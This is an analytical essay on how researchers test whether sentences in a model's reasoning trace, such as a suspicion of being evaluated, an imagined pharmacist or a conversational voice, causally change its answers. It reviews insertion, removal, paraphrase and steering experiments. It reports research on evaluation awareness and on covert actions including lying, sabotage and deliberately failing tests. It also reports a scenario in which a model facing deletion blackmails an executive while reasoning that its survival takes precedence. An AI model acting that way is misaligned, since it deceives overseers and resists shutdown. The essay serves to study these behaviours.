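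The measure ω depends heavily on how common an answer is to begin with. For two possible answers, the formula reduces to ω = d / √(q(1 − q)), where d is the shift and q is the answer's initial share. A shift of five points from 50% gives 0.1, but a shift from 2% to 7% gives 0.36. This may explain how natural traces produced an ω of 0.31 when no shift exceeded 3.7 points. When a paper reports only ω, it helps to ask for the percentages.

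Both ways of looking at the result show a small effect for insertion in the middle of a trace. With two evenly split answers, an ω of 0.06 is a shift of 3 points, and the shift is smaller when the split is less even. On the political benchmark, the sentence that moved answers by 11.3 points at the start of the trace had an ω of only 0.01 a third of the way through. The researchers infer that models settle on the direction of an answer early and mention the test afterwards, in which case the mention reflects the answer instead of causing it.

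The position result fits that account, but it could have another explanation. A sentence at the very start of a trace has no earlier reasoning to compete with, so the model may treat it almost as part of the question. Inserting a sentence there would then be closer to changing the prompt than to imitating a suspicion that normally arises partway through. A researcher can separate the two explanations by finding out when the model settles on an answer. Bogdan and colleagues did something similar when they left out the part of each trace after which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. If mid-trace insertions still have no effect in traces where the answer remains open, early commitment can't explain the result.

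Pooling also hides differences between the models. Qwen3-32B produced most of the effect on safety, while every other model's ω on that benchmark stayed below 0.08. On the political questions, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points toward left-leaning answers, while the other models that moved became more noncommittal. One model's 26-point shift adds only about 3 points to an average over eight models, and opposite shifts in other models cancel part of that. Most of the individual effects were small too, but anyone relying on the average would greatly underestimate the shift in GPT-OSS-120b's political answers.

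### Sentences the model would not have written

The inserted sentence is the weakest part of an insertion test. Knecht and colleagues used a few sentences about evaluation that were general enough to fit every benchmark. The models may have ignored sentences this general because they would not have written them.

Macar and colleagues tested handwritten edits in a scenario where a model, playing an email assistant, learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and other reasons to hesitate into its reasoning, then measured how often it blackmailed the executive. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate, but some sentences the model itself generated at the same point reduced it by up to 100%.

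In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of the handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text immediately around the insertion, close to the 67.4% for the model's own sentences. The final decisions hardly changed, so the model presumably returned to its earlier plan later in the trace. An experimenter who read only the few lines after the insertion would wrongly conclude that the edit had changed the decision.

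The comparison does not control for how specific the sentences are. A sentence the model writes at that point may refer to the particular emails and people in the scenario, while a handwritten one tends to be general. The larger effect of the model's sentences could come from their better fit or from the extra content. A stricter comparison would match the sentences for detail as well as broad meaning.

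Using the model's own sentences also means that chance decides which sentence follows a given cut. Two continuations from the same cut share all the text before it, so if only one contains "the user might be testing me", nothing before the cut can explain a difference in their later answers. Earlier text could explain the difference between two separately generated traces, because the one that mentions a test may have diverged from the other long before the mention.

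The drawback is that suspicion can be rare. If the model raises it in 1% of draws at a given point in the trace, a researcher needs about 100 draws to get one usable sentence. Aranguri, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, built a tool to monitor models for awareness of being tested, which could also help researchers choose the point where an inserted suspicion would be least out of place. At each sentence boundary, the tool appends "The user might be testing" to the trace, reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of the phrase, and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the exact probability that the model would have written those words there.

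### Observers that come back

Removing the imagined observer avoids adding invented sentences to the trace, but the model often writes the deleted idea again. Knecht and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts to get a continuation that never mentioned a test. Most models needed several attempts, and many traces reached the limit.

If a model had a 66% chance of raising the suspicion again on each attempt, only about one trace in 4,000 would fail 20 times in a row. If the chance were 95%, about a third would. Frequent failures therefore mean that on some questions the model raises the suspicion again almost every time. If the researcher drops these traces, the experiment loses the cases in which the model is most inclined to think about an observer.

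In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) cut traces from Qwen3-32B just before a sentence about being tested and let the model continue each trace once. In 66% of the continuations, the model wrote about the same kind of test again. Of these returns, 53% came in the first new sentence and 78% within the first four. Most traces in the "removed" condition therefore still had an imagined observer, and the researchers concluded that this part of their experiment could not show whether the sentence mattered.

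Macar and colleagues resample until an idea stays out of the trace, and call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience. In the blackmail scenario, replacing a sentence once made every type of sentence look about equally important, but when the researchers resampled until the content stayed out, plans stood out as influential. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", are what a reader looking for a motive would have picked out. They disappeared after one to four attempts and had the least effect of any type, almost none, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

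But resampling until an idea disappears has its own weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the continuations from some point are short and end in compliance, and half are long and end in refusal. The short ones mention a test 10% of the time and the long ones 70% of the time, only because the long ones contain more sentences, and the mention has no effect on the answer. Of 100 continuations, 45 short ones and 15 long ones never mention a test, so 25% of those 60 refuse, compared with 50% of the full set. The researcher would report that removing the observer halves refusals, but the rate fell only because the filter kept a larger share of the short continuations.

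Comparing the lengths of the surviving continuations and the controls would reveal this bias. A better control would filter the control continuations in the same way, for instance by rejecting any that return to an unrelated idea about as common and persistent as the removed one. Knecht and colleagues continued once from just after the sentence, which controls for the cut but not for this selection. The selection could have made their removal effects too large or too small, depending on which continuations survived.

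The tendency to suspect a test seems to depend more on the question than on the individual trace. Aranguri scored Kimi K2.5's traces on a set of harmful requests by the highest probability his tool gave the phrase at any point in each trace. Whether the trace itself stated a suspicion explained 0.4% of the variation in these scores, compared with 24.9% for whether any of 100 attempts at the same request produced a suspicious trace. Deleting the sentence leaves the question in place, which helps explain why the sentence returns.

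Removing every mention of an observer may also leave the behavior in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (optional labels for kinds of data in Python code) more often during tests. After resampling removed every detected mention of a test, the gap between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. If removing the mentions doesn't change the behavior, that shows only that the written observer made no difference.

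### Evidence that the observer does change behavior

Three other sets of experiments found effects where Knecht and colleagues found little. The earliest was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports counterfactual tests on OpenAI's o3 in which reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberately failing a test, less common. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, writes that in these tests removing the awareness increased covert behavior and inserting it reduced it. OpenAI has since cited o3 as a case in which awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

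When insertion and removal agree, the evidence is stronger than from either alone, because the two methods usually fail in different ways. Inserted sentences tend to fit the trace badly, and the model tends to write removed ones again. Either problem would normally hide an effect. But Apollo Research's summary gives no effect size, so we can't tell from it whether o3's response was larger than the small shifts that Knecht and colleagues measured.

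Apollo Research's other figures limit how much the written observer could explain. The collaboration also trained o3 to follow rules against deception, which cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across the test scenarios. The researchers warn that part of this improvement may come from the model recognizing the tests. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. Even if every one of those would have contained a covert action without the mention, the rate would have been only 4.9%. If the two rates cover the same scenarios, written awareness can't account for most of the improvement, though awareness that the model didn't write down might account for more.

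Aranguri and Joseph Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, studied Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety. They compared continuations that started just before and just after a sentence about being tested, and found that the sentence made the model more likely to refuse. This finding conflicts most directly with the null results, because Kimi K2.5 was one of the eight models that Knecht and colleagues tested.

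Zhuang and Aranguri then asked whether the supposed purpose of the test matters. They sampled 500 traces for each of the 55 harmful FORTRESS requests on which Qwen3-32B most often mentioned a test. In some traces the suspected test is of ability ("the user is testing my ability to follow instructions"), and in others it is of safety ("the user is testing my boundaries").

| What the trace mentions | Share of traces that refuse |
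| --- | --- |
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 79.8% |
| Both kinds | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 77.2% |

In these natural traces, both kinds of suspicion go with more refusal than no suspicion does. The paper describes their relationships with refusal as opposite, which is true only when the two are compared with each other. The table also mixes different requests, and a blatantly dangerous request may prompt both a refusal and a suspicion of a test. When each request counts equally, the gap in refusal rates between a suspected safety test and no suspicion shrinks from 45 points to 35, which suggests that the mix of requests inflates the raw difference.

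The insertion experiment removes this problem. For each of 52 requests, the researchers took one trace that never mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a short statement about being tested, and sampled 50 continuations. They tried five statements about ability, six about safety, and the neutral "The user is testing me". Compared with the neutral statement, all six safety statements increased refusals, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five ability statements reduced them, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. The paper calls these changes in compliance in one paragraph, but its discussion and other results show that they are changes in refusal. The best contrast was between a test of the ability to "follow complex instructions" and a test of "my ability to refuse", with refusal rates 21.9 points apart.

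If the kind of statement made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance that at least 10 of the 11 shifts would agree with the prediction or at least 10 would disagree. This calculation treats the 11 comparisons as independent, although they share the same traces and neutral statement. But an unusual result for the neutral statement would push all 11 shifts in the same direction, and here the two groups moved in opposite directions. OLMo-3-32B-Think, a model from another developer, showed the same general pattern, including the one ability statement that had the opposite of the predicted effect.

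These results show that the wording of a suspected test can change behavior. Both sentences compared were about a test, so the results don't show how a model that suspects a test behaves differently from one that suspects nothing. Zhuang and Aranguri limit their causal claim in the same way. The phrase "my ability to refuse" also mentions refusal as well as an observer, so the observer may not explain the whole contrast.

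### What could reconcile the results

Differences between models explain part of the conflict. Qwen3-32B, which responded to the wording of a suspected test in Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment, also produced most of the safety effect that Knecht and colleagues found, so the two teams' results for that model may be consistent. The results for Kimi K2.5 are harder to reconcile. Its ω on the safety benchmark was below 0.08, yet a sentence about testing made it refuse more on FORTRESS, so something other than the model has to account for the difference.

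The benchmark is the most likely explanation. Knecht and colleagues used the models as released, without jailbreaks or system prompts, and acknowledge that this produced little unsafe or misaligned behavior. An observer can't make a model much safer when it is already behaving well. If 2% of answers are harmful and suspecting a test eliminates all of them, the shift is 2 points and ω is only 0.14. On the FORTRESS requests that Zhuang and Aranguri chose, Qwen3-32B refused about 45% of the time, so its refusal rate could rise or fall substantially.

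This floor effect explains the insertion results better than the removal results. If suspicion had been suppressing harmful behavior, removing it should have increased that behavior, even from a low starting rate. Removal did little, so either the models would have behaved well on those questions anyway, or they remained somewhat suspicious without writing it in the trace. The floor effect also doesn't explain the results on the moral and political benchmarks, where neither answer counts as misbehavior.

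Zhuang and Aranguri kept the 55 requests that led the model to mention testing most. These probably include many where the model could easily give either answer, so a small change to its reasoning can change the answer. Their estimate of 21.9 points is reasonable for requests like these but probably too high for the average request.

The wording of the inserted sentences may account for more of the disagreement. Because the sentences had to suit four benchmarks, they couldn't be specific about what the supposed tester wants. If some models treated them as a test of obedience and others as a test of caution, the effects would partly cancel. The political results appear to fit this pattern, since one model moved left and others became noncommittal. In that case, the broad experiment would have underestimated the effect of specific suspicions, though its finding that a vague suspicion has little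 effect would be correct.

The origin of the sentences explains less than it first appears to. Zhuang and Aranguri's statements came from outside the trace, and some were abstract phrases, yet they changed refusals by up to 13 points relative to the neutral statement. Handwritten edits did fail in the blackmail scenario, and Knecht and colleagues also inserted sentences from outside the trace, but a sentence that doesn't fit may weaken an effect without eliminating it.

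Written suspicion may also have a real but modest effect, while something else influences the answer more. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that an internal signal of being tested barely correlated with what models said about being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suppressed neurons associated with suspicion in QwQ-32B. The model then refused less, but they attributed only 4% to 10% of that drop to the loss of the written statements.

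Kimi K2.5 is the best model for settling the dispute because the results conflict most directly there. One could run it on FORTRESS and on the safety benchmark that Knecht and colleagues used, choosing from each only requests that it refuses between 25% and 75% of the time. One would then insert four kinds of text at the same relative positions in both sets of traces: Knecht and colleagues' general sentences, Zhuang and Aranguri's specific ones, suspicions that the model produces at that point, and an unrelated control sentence. If every kind of suspicion affects answers on FORTRESS and none does on the other benchmark, the requests explain the conflict. If the specific sentences affect answers on both benchmarks and the general ones on neither, the wording explains it. If only the model's own suspicions affect answers, earlier insertion tests have been measuring how well models ignore text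 they didn't write.

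## Testing whether the figure adds anything to what it says

An inserted sentence usually contains both a figure and a message, as in "A pharmacist would object that this is per kilogram." To find out which affects the answer, a researcher can rewrite the sentence to give the same advice without attributing it to anyone, and see whether the answers change.

### Four versions of one trace

The comparison needs four versions of the same trace, called arms, each of which the model continues to an answer. Arm A keeps the original passage, and a second model rewords that passage for the other three. The percentages below come from two invented experiments and give the share of runs that end in the right dose, 200 milligrams.

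| Arm | Passage in the trace | Correct if the pharmacist adds little | Correct if the pharmacist adds a lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: original | "A pharmacist would object that this is per kilogram." | 62% | 62% |
| B: new wording, same figure, same advice | "A pharmacist would point out that the dose is for each kilogram." | 61% | 61% |
| C: new wording, no figure, same advice | "Note that the dose is for each kilogram." | 60% | 48% |
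| D: new wording, same figure, opposite advice | "A pharmacist would point out that the dose is the total, whatever the weight." | 35% | 35% |

Three subtractions give the results:

rewriting artefact = A − B

effect of the figure = B − C

effect of the content = B − D

In the first experiment, the artefact is 1 point, the figure's effect is 1 point and the content's effect is 26 points. The model uses the advice and hardly responds to the pharmacist.

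Arm B is needed because rewriting alone can lower the score. Suppose any rewording lowers it by 10 points because the new text fits badly with the rest of the trace. A researcher comparing A directly with C would attribute those 10 points to the pharmacist. Comparing B with C avoids this, as long as the two rewrites fit the trace equally well.

Arm D checks that the model uses the passage at all. If D also came out at 61%, the near-equality of B and C would mean little, because the model would be ignoring the passage. But the 26-point and 1-point gaps aren't directly comparable, because the first is between right and wrong advice and the second is between having a pharmacist and not having one. An extra arm without the passage would show how much of the 26 points comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice misleading.

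### How small an effect the test can detect

B is at 61% and C at 60%, with 500 runs per arm, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. The figure's effect is therefore between −5 and +7 points, and the content's effect is between 20 and 32. The experiment shows that the pharmacist matters much less than the advice, but it doesn't rule out the pharmacist having a small effect in either direction. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,000 runs per arm.

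These margins assume that the runs are independent. If a researcher makes 50 rewrites for each arm and continues each one ten times, runs from the same rewrite will tend to agree. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 between them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, and the margin grows from 6 points to about 10. Running a single rewrite 500 times would not solve this, because the result would apply to that one rewrite rather than to imagined pharmacists in general. Comparing the arms question by question recovers some of the lost precision.

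The model may also bring a pharmacist back later in arm C, as models often do with deleted ideas. These runs make C more like B and shrink the measured effect, so the researcher should report how often this happens.

### When the pharmacist matters

In the second experiment, C drops to 48%. The same advice now works better by 13 points when the figure gives it, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 19, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

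This still doesn't show that the model responds to an imagined expert. Removing the pharmacist also removed the suggestion that somebody disagrees and the word "pharmacist", which might direct the model toward what it has learned about medicines. More rewrites can distinguish these explanations. If "somebody would point out" brings accuracy back to 61%, the suggestion of disagreement is enough. If "pharmacist" does so but "somebody" and "plumber" don't, expertise or the word's association with medicine matters.

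The difference B − C also measures the figure's effect only when the advice is right. A figure might add almost nothing to good advice, which the model can recognize as good, and still make bad advice more persuasive. A fifth arm with the opposite advice and no pharmacist would test for this. If that arm scored 45% in the first experiment, against 35% in D, the pharmacist would be lowering the score by 10 points when the advice was wrong, and the 1-point difference between B and C would not have shown this.

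The design works best for advisers because their advice makes sense without them. "This may be a test" contains no advice, so removing the observer leaves nothing. The researcher needs a sentence that includes a recommendation, such as "A grader would want a referral to a doctor", which can become "The answer should include a referral to a doctor". "The user is probably a worried parent" also needs a recommendation added, since it only describes the user.

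### Paraphrase tests since 2023

Researchers have compared A and B for several years, but for a different reason. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's choice of words encodes useful information that people can't read. The researchers had another model reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and the original model continued from each reworded version. The rewording model never saw the question, so it was unlikely to introduce a better answer. The researchers didn't reword whole traces, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and any paraphrase would preserve it.

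On almost all of the eight multiple-choice tasks, accuracy after rewording was close to the original. This suggests that rewording itself has little effect on accuracy, but most of the tasks could hardly have shown a large effect. On seven of the eight, accuracy with reasoning was within 5 points of accuracy without it, so even a paraphrase that removed the whole benefit of reasoning would have changed accuracy little. The exception was a set of algebra problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The traces also averaged four sentences, much shorter than those of current reasoning models.

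Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, for example if rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. A four-arm test should therefore report how the whole distribution of answers changes, as well as accuracy.

In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues mention an idea much closer to the question about figures. The style of the reasoning might improve answers by prompting the model to imitate "a more cautious or thoughtful agent", even if the reasoning itself doesn't explain the answer. They cite earlier evidence against this but don't test it. Their paraphrases weren't designed to do so, and careful reasoning usually still sounds careful after rewording, so Arm C has to remove the agent deliberately.

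Their published example also shows how easily a paraphrase can change the content. The conclusion in the original trace is that "the only similarity between light and sound is that they are both waves". The paraphrase keeps the point that both are waves but ends with an emphasis on how they "differ in many fundamental ways". In the dose question, a similar drift could turn "is per kilogram" into "may depend on weight", which no longer implies that the model should multiply. People who don't know the results should check that B and C contain the same facts, stated with the same confidence.

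*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the test across languages, along with the other tests that Lanham and colleagues proposed, and checks some of the results after adjusting for trace length and the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence matters for the four arms too, since a model that is already almost certain of 200 milligrams will give that answer in every arm.

In the paraphrasability measure from *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), a second model rewrites the trace with the same meaning and roughly the same number of words. Arms B and C need the same matching, because a sentence without a pharmacist tends to be shorter. Padding the shorter version is a poor substitute. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and long rows slightly lowered it on some tasks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really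 Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces a trace with a single set of three dots, citing evidence that repeated filler makes measurements less reliable.

If its main rewriting service fails, the software behind the paraphrasability measure tries another, then falls back on simple synonym replacement if that fails too. If arm C ended up with more of these crude rewrites than arm B, their effect could be mistaken for the effect of removing the figure, so it is worth checking for this imbalance in any such experiment.

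The same paper tests its measures on models with known faults, including one that receives the correct answer in advance and has to write plausible reasoning for it. A researcher could check the four-arm test in a similar way, by telling a model in its prompt to multiply by weight only if a pharmacist recommends it and then running the four arms. The figure should have a large effect. If the test misses it, a null result on ordinary traces is very little evidence that the figure has no effect there.

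A model might also recognize that a passage isn't its own and give it less weight. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) examines whether models notice edits to their reasoning, including when another model has paraphrased the first half of a trace. For the four arms, it matters most whether B and C are equally easy to notice. If a model writes about pharmacists constantly, a version without one may stand out more.

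### Passages that the model ignores

Many passages will show no effect from the figure because the model makes little use of anything in them. Zhao and colleagues scored each step of a trace by how much altering its numbers changed the model's confidence in its answer, and found that a few steps accounted for most of the effect. In a small DeepSeek model's traces on competition mathematics, the average score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

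A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless, because another step may contain the same information, in which case altering either one alone has no effect. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by deleting the lowest-scoring steps from traces and giving the model the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy with up to half of the steps deleted, but lost accuracy quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted instead. So most of the low-scoring steps were unnecessary even when removed together.

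They then trained a model on 300 traces with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. On one set of mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed at 88% while its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the reduction is one-third, since 488 is about two-thirds of 732.

Some of the decorative steps were checks of earlier work. This matters for imagined figures because a judging model may assign a line such as "wait, let me check" to a separate critical voice. In one kind of test, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. Sometimes the model used the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it repeated the error despite the check, so a critic in the trace can be right without influencing the answer.

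In the four-arm test, passages picked at random will therefore mostly be ones where neither the pharmacist nor the advice matters. A researcher can first compare B with D to find passages whose advice the model uses. The comparison between B and C then needs fresh runs, because the selected passages will tend to be ones where B scored well by luck, and reusing those scores would exaggerate the figure's effect. This screening can also miss passages where the figure matters but its advice doesn't, for example because the figure makes the model more cautious in general. Testing some of the rejected passages can help catch these cases.

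### Training on dialogue and on monologue

Kim and colleagues made the closest existing comparison, but they changed the models' training data rather than the contents of a single trace. They used Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

A larger model wrote 3,600 dialogues in which two, three or four characters solve such puzzles together. The researchers kept 600 that reached the right answer, 500 for training and 100 for validation. The larger model also wrote correct solutions to the same 600 problems as monologues. One copy of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, learned to reproduce the dialogues, another the monologues, and a third had no such preparation. All three then practiced Countdown by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for correct formatting.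 The researchers tested the models on 1,024 new puzzles after every ten training steps, and repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Model and training step | Tuned on dialogue | Tuned on monologue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, step 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama, step 150 | 40% | about 18% |

The untuned Qwen model was at about 6% at step 40. Monologue tuning therefore accounts for 22 of the 32 points by which dialogue tuning beat no tuning, and the dialogue format accounts for at most the other 10. With 1,024 test puzzles, the margin of error on those 10 points is about 4, so they aren't due to chance in which puzzles were in the test. That margin doesn't cover chance differences between training runs, which only repeated training can measure.

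The two tuned versions of Qwen later reached almost the same accuracy, so dialogue mainly helped Qwen learn faster. The Llama version tuned on monologue stayed well behind the one tuned on dialogue. The paper's main text says that models tuned on dialogue end up more accurate, but the figure caption says that both kinds eventually converge.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure drives the improvement, because the dialogue and monologue training examples cover the same problems and reach the same answers. But the reasoning in the two versions can also differ in substance. In one published pair of examples, the task is to find two numbers from their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. The monologue immediately accepts both candidate pairs. In the dialogue, one character wrongly rejects a pair, the other replies "Wait a second", and the first admits the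 mistake. The dialogue therefore trains the model on an error and its correction, which the monologue doesn't include.

In terms of the four arms, the comparison changes the figures and the advice together. A short example of a Countdown dialogue in the paper also contains the line "Wait, let me recalculate", while the matching monologue checks its answer without correcting anything. One example can't show how common such corrections were in the puzzle dialogues. But the instructions for writing dialogues included the point that disagreements can help the reasoning, which would encourage corrections. The instructions for monologues called only for step-by-step reasoning.

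The Llama experiment hints that separate speakers aren't essential. The researchers joined the characters' reasoning into one continuous block to keep the lengths comparable, and the advantage over monologue was at least as large as in Qwen. If the joining also removed the speakers' labels, the questions and corrections must have produced most of that advantage. A cleaner experiment would be to rewrite each dialogue as one person's reasoning, keeping every mistake and correction. If a model tuned on those texts learned as fast as one tuned on the dialogues, the speakers would have added nothing.

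A statistical analysis in the same paper has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy comes through conversational behavior rather than strategies such as checking and backtracking. They report a total effect of 0.26, with 0.07 coming through conversational behavior, 0.01 through conversation that encourages those strategies, about zero through the strategies alone, and 0.06 through none of these. These parts sum to only 0.14, although the paper presents them as a full breakdown. The categories also overlap, because the judge counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, and a sentence like that often begins a correction. So the analysis can't separate the effect of a debate's style from the effect of the error-checking within it.

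The researchers also tested whether the benefit carries over to another subject. They tuned models on Countdown dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge 23,299 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. These models improved faster at first than untuned ones. But this test had no group tuned on monologues, and on Countdown, tuning on monologues gave models most of the head start over untuned ones that tuning on dialogues did. The faster progress could therefore come from practice with any worked solutions in the right format.

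### Why faster learning is not an effect on one answer

Even a perfect training comparison would test something different from the four arms. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to every later problem, while the four arms keep the weights fixed and change one passage. Training on dialogue could therefore improve the model's answers even if no particular speaker in a later trace affects them.

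Reinforcement learning can also turn a small early difference into a large one. It strengthens whatever text led to a reward, so a model that almost never solves a puzzle has little to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning on dialogue makes a model try more alternatives and succeed in 5% of its first attempts, while a model tuned on monologue succeeds in 2%. The first model then gets two and a half times as many correct traces to learn from, and its lead can grow with every step. A 10-point gap at step 40 might begin as a much smaller difference in how the two models write.

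The untuned Qwen model provides some evidence that conversational behavior can matter more during learning than afterwards. Shifts of perspective in its traces became more common until about step 160, then began to decline as the model became able to reach answers with fewer of them. The decline doesn't show that the remaining shifts had no effect, since they may have been the ones still needed.

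A researcher could combine the two methods by taking the model tuned on dialogue at steps 40 and 250, finding the points where one speaker corrects another, and running the four arms on those passages. If removing the speaker lowers accuracy at step 40 but not at step 250, the speaker helped early in training but was no longer needed by step 250. If removing the speaker makes no difference at either step but reversing the correction does at both, the model was using the correction regardless of who made it.

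## Steering personas and voices inside the model

Rewriting a trace can only test a voice that the model has written down. Steering changes the model's activations instead, and the model still generates the text, so the researcher doesn't have to write a sentence that fits its surroundings. But the change is harder to interpret, because a label such as "surprise" or "planner" is only the researcher's guess at what the steered activations represent.

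### Finding a direction and adding it

A persona vector v is the difference between a model's average activations under two contrasting instructions. Herrmann and colleagues used "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline" for their planner persona. Computing each vector takes about 2,000 responses. Steering adds αv to the activation a in a chosen layer, and the projection of a onto v, ⟨v, a⟩ / ‖v‖, gives the persona's score.

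Steering adds αv to the activations at a layer, which raises their projection onto v by exactly α‖v‖, whatever v represents, because ⟨v, αv⟩ / ‖v‖ = α‖v‖. So a higher planner score at that layer is not evidence that v has anything to do with planners. That evidence has to come from what the model writes after steering.

The two instructions also differ in more than the persona, since one names a role and the other forbids an activity. The vector may therefore represent planning, which a model can do without imagining a planner. The researcher could separate the two by asking for a plan in both sets of runs and mentioning a planner in only one, much as arms B and C separate a figure from its message in text.

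Averaging can hide disagreement between the examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that individual activation differences had similar lengths across datasets, but the lengths of their averages varied widely. Differences that point in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. A short average therefore suggests that the model may have no single "planner" direction, and researchers will miss this sign if they rescale every vector to a standard length.

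A sparse autoencoder starts without a chosen concept. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is that feature's activity, which is usually zero. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading texts in which it is active. To steer with a feature, they add s·dᵢ to the activation, where s is the chosen strength.

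### Feature 30939

Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, they sampled about 50 passages that activated it, and a judging model decided which passages were conversational. They kept the features whose passages were mostly conversational and which tended to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence.

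They picked feature 30939 from these candidates. It responds to tokens such as "Oh!", and another judging model summarized it as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". Its passages were 65.7% conversational, a higher share than for about 99% of features.

They then added the feature's direction at every token while the model solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles, the arithmetic task from their training experiments. The last three columns of the table show the change in the average count per trace.

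| Steering strength | Accuracy | Questions and answers | Conflicts of perspective | Checks of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 23.8% | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| 0 | 27.1% | – | – | – |
| +10 | 54.8% | +2.2 | +1.1 | +5.8 |

If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two of these accuracies is about 4 points. The gain of 27.7 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop of 3.3 points could be.

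This imbalance isn't surprising, because the feature is active on only 0.016% of tokens in ordinary text, so there may have been little of it to subtract. The experiment shows what happens when the feature is artificially added at every token, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary trace. To test its ordinary effect, a researcher could set the feature to zero wherever it is naturally active and leave the other tokens unchanged.

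Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy was on average 4.2 points higher with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8). It was much higher with feature 30939 than with either group. Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational dynamics, rather than arbitrary disturbance, drive the improvement.

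The comparison makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance explains feature 30939's effect, but it is weaker evidence that the feature works because it is conversational. If that were the reason, other conversational features should have had more of the same effect. But the randomly chosen ones only had to be more conversational than average, so many were probably much less conversational than feature 30939.

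The two random groups also differ because the conversational features had to activate near the start of sentences and the others didn't. A feature that activates there might prompt the model to begin a new step, even if it has nothing to do with conversation. Non-conversational features that activate near the start of sentences would be a better control.

### Surprise without a second speaker

In one of the published puzzles, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it writes a short paragraph, uses numbers it wasn't given, such as 2.5, and gets the wrong answer. With steering at +10, it opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", tries one combination after another, starts many sentences with "Wait", and arrives at (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The printed parts of this trace mention no adviser or other person, and the model writes as the same "I" when it proposes a combination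 and when it rejects it.

A simpler explanation than a debate between personas is that the added direction makes expressions of surprise such as "Wait" more likely. In text, these often come before a correction or a new attempt, so the model goes on to write one. Surprise can therefore lead to checking without any persona being involved. This works particularly well in Countdown because a wrong result is easy to detect, such as 82 when the target is 75.

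The number of attempts could account for most of the gain. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has a 10% chance of success. A model that makes three attempts would solve 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of puzzles, and one that makes eight would solve 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. The steered example is many times longer than the unsteered one. Kim and colleagues adjusted for trace length when they compared conversational behaviors, but the accuracies of 27.1% and 54.8% are unadjusted. A fairer comparison would give the unsteered model as many tokens as the steered one, by telling it to try again whenever it stops.

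The scoring also needs a check. A language model judged an answer correct if its final value matched the target, but this criterion doesn't include the rule that an answer may use only the given numbers, once each. A short program could test both conditions.

Alternatively, steering might increase both dialogue and accuracy without the dialogue improving accuracy. For example, it might switch the model from brief answers to the long reasoning style it learned from DeepSeek-R1. That style contains more questions and objections, and it also leaves more room for arithmetic, which could improve accuracy by itself.

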